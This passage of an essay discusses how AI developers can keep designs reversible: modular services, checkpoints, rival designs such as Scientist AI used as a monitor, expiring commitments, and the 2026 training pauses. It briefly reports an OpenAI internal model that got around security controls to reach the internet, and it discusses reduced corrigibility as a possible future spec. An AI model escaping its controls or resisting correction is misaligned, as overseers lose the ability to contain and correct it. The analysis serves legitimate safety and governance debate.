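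Interfaces have two drawbacks. Parts that any supplier could replace often run slower than parts designed for each other, and the interface itself can become locked in. For example, the internet's address format let very different networks communicate, but it proved harder to change than almost anything connected to it.

A neural network is harder to divide up, because training adjusts all its parameters together. Drexler proposed drawing the boundaries outside the network, by building advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. People could then restrict or replace one service without rebuilding the others. He expected this to ease the problem of controlling AI but not solve it, and warned that such services could also help someone build a dangerous agent. Developers have since put most of their effort into general models, although the tools and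 monitors around these models can often be replaced.

Saved copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, are a much cheaper precaution. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and a copy from which training can resume might need eight times as much. A hundred of these larger copies would fill 1,600 terabytes. At about $20 per terabyte per month for cloud storage, they would cost about $32,000 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of the training run. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o within days because it still had the model.

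A checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the fault was introduced, and a developer who goes back to it loses whatever the model has learned since. Keeping more checkpoints also gives attackers more copies to steal.

### Preparing for a change in behaviour

Forethought suggests building "transition infrastructure", which means doing some of the work for a change before deciding whether to make it. A company could write an alternative model spec and consult the people who would have to approve it. It could also prepare training examples and tests for the new behaviour, try them on a small internal model, and let a limited group of users get used to the result.

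Doing most of the work on a new spec in advance would let a company adopt it sooner. A company that releases a model every month, for example, could apply the new spec to its next model if only two weeks of work remained. The preparation takes some staff time and computing power, which the company wastes if it never makes the change. Forethought proposes this without testing how much time it would save.

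It is hard to know which changes to prepare. Forethought's main candidate is reduced corrigibility, meaning a model would be less willing to accept correction from people and more inclined to act on its own view of what is good. Forethought acknowledges that this is disputed. The example fits poorly with the goal of reversibility, because a model that accepts less correction could be harder to change back. Preparing tests for such a model makes sense, but being able to switch to it quickly could itself be dangerous.

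Forethought also wants developers to look for "wet cement" moments, when a new feature arrives and nobody has yet settled how models should behave. One such feature is the ability to act as an agent that deals with people other than its user. Claude might give a customer an absurdly generous discount for asking nicely, or drive a very hard bargain. It is also unclear how far users should be able to tell an agent to mislead others. Another is camera access, which could let a model see a user's room and infer things the user never mentioned.

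Looking for these moments takes little effort, since a few people could review each new feature before release. It is also a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because the company can notice that it is choosing a default even if it does not know which one is best. Nearly every new feature sets some precedent, so reviewers would need to concentrate on areas where a bad default could do real damage, such as honesty towards third parties, and leave aside most details of a model's manner.

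### Funding rival designs

Developers can switch to a different design only if one exists. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. One component would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty, and neither would have goals or take actions. Even before such a system could replace ordinary agents, it might be useful for supervising them. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the developer could block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

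Another proposal, guaranteed-safe AI, comes from a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. For a system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows, and the specification could forbid overloading any line. The verifier would then prove that the system obeys this rule, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The result is only as reliable as the world model, so the method suits power grids much better than open-ended work with people, who are harder to model.

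Both were still research programmes in 2026. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on guaranteed-safe methods. The leading products remained general models that can act as agents, and nobody had shown that either alternative could match them across the same range of tasks. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That is about 2,700 times LawZero's initial funding.

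That gap makes success less likely, but it also means the bet is small. Spending $30 million is worthwhile if it adds more than a 3% chance of a benefit worth $1 billion. Such bets suit governments and donors better than companies, whose rivals could copy a published design.

### Commitments that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Its modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's founding agreements were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years, and those agreements came into force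 four years later.

A developer could put expiry dates on a model spec, an interface standard or permission to use a less readable architecture. Staff would then have to decide to keep the old choice, whereas at present it stays in place unless someone decides to change it. This would help because hurried staff tend to reuse whatever they already have.

A commitment that expires on a calendar date may last too long, given how quickly AI changes. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold during a two-year commitment. Forethought suggests that a commitment could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

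Expiry dates do not guarantee a real review. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in 2006. Good rules can also lapse when they are inconvenient, so expiry dates suit choices people are unsure about better than protections they know they will need.

### The cost of being cautious alone

Many of these measures would fail the switching test, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Competition makes this worse, as the table illustrates with invented payoffs for one of two rival firms.

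| | Rival is cautious | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 6 | 1 |
| Firm cuts corners | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 2 more by cutting corners. But if both reason this way, each earns 3 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation is easier when the firms meet repeatedly. Suppose each firm is cautious until it catches the other cutting corners, then is never cautious again. A firm that cuts corners first gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in every later one, so caution is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 40%. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, that chance must be at least 63%. Caution is therefore easier to sustain when firms can quickly see what their rivals are doing.

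Anthropic has acted cautiously on its own before. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale.

Anthropic later withdrew a firmer promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under a new version of the policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the prediction in the table and shows that a company can reverse its safety commitments as easily as its other decisions.

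### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers nevertheless held back training later that year. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without an incident prompting it to. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

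The delay came at a good time for reversibility, because a developer can still change its data and architecture fairly easily just before pretraining. But a delay helps only if the developer uses it to reconsider the design, and fixing security issues does not make a design easier to replace. The number of issues also doesn't indicate how serious they were. According to UA.News, smaller research projects continued, which would make up part of the lost time.

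Investors did not punish the company. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although UA.News notes that a broker recommended them and a major index added them the same day. Six weeks is also a short pause, and Anthropic had just raised a lot of money. A company with less cash, or one behind its competitors, might find the same delay much harder.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The wait gives testers a chance to find a fault before the model helps design its successor. Suppose testers take 30 days on average to find a serious fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have about a 37% chance of finding it within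 14 days, 86% within 60 and 95% within 90. If this is roughly right, Anthropic's wait establishes the practice but is too short to provide most of its benefit.

### Attempts to coordinate

The companies say that acting alone is not enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on this agreement.

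In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving that probability to one in four lowers its perplexity to 4.

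Perplexity is a reasonable choice, because OpenAI found that better prediction also improves reasoning that a model does not write out. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on this measure, which would help rivals see what it is doing. But developers calculate perplexity in different ways, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that this makes their figures hard to compare.

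Outside inspection could show rivals and the public more. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and auditing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both have given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain a company that treats them as a formality.

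Legislation could bind companies that would not join voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself, though Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. A law would also remove the risk that a private agreement among competitors to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

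Regulation could also create lock-in if the leading companies wrote rules that only they could afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to entrench its dominance in this way. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to decide which companies those are. That decision matters because a small company with an unusual design may be the most likely source of an alternative.

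### When it is better to settle early

Keeping every option open has a drawback even when developers aren't racing each other. If a practice is clearly good, standardising on it early makes it harder for a company to abandon under pressure, because the increasing returns that entrench bad designs would entrench it too. Forethought suggests looking for behaviour that would be good in almost any future, and names deep honesty and impartiality between small groups. It acknowledges that this list is short, and leaves out corrigibility because complete obedience could help a small group seize power.

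Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices too. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This is his own account, and thezvi points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, the mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to copy.

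There is also a good case against spreading effort over many designs. Suppose a rival design has a 5% chance of replacing the present one. Safety research that applies only to the rival must be 20 times as valuable if the rival wins to match the expected value of research on the systems companies are building now. Present systems already have serious faults, and a method that makes them more honest or easier to monitor helps immediately, so work on current models is probably the better choice for most safety researchers. Modest funding for alternatives is still worthwhile, partly because the first few researchers on a neglected design are likely to learn more than the thousandth on a popular one.

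Standards can also set a goal without prescribing the method. OpenAI says shared safety standards must accommodate different technical approaches, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. For example, a rule that outside experts must be able to detect dangerous behaviour in a model could be permanent, but the tests they use should expire every year or two. This is because a test designed for written chains of thought could miss the dangers of a different architecture, or block a safer one that reasons in another way.
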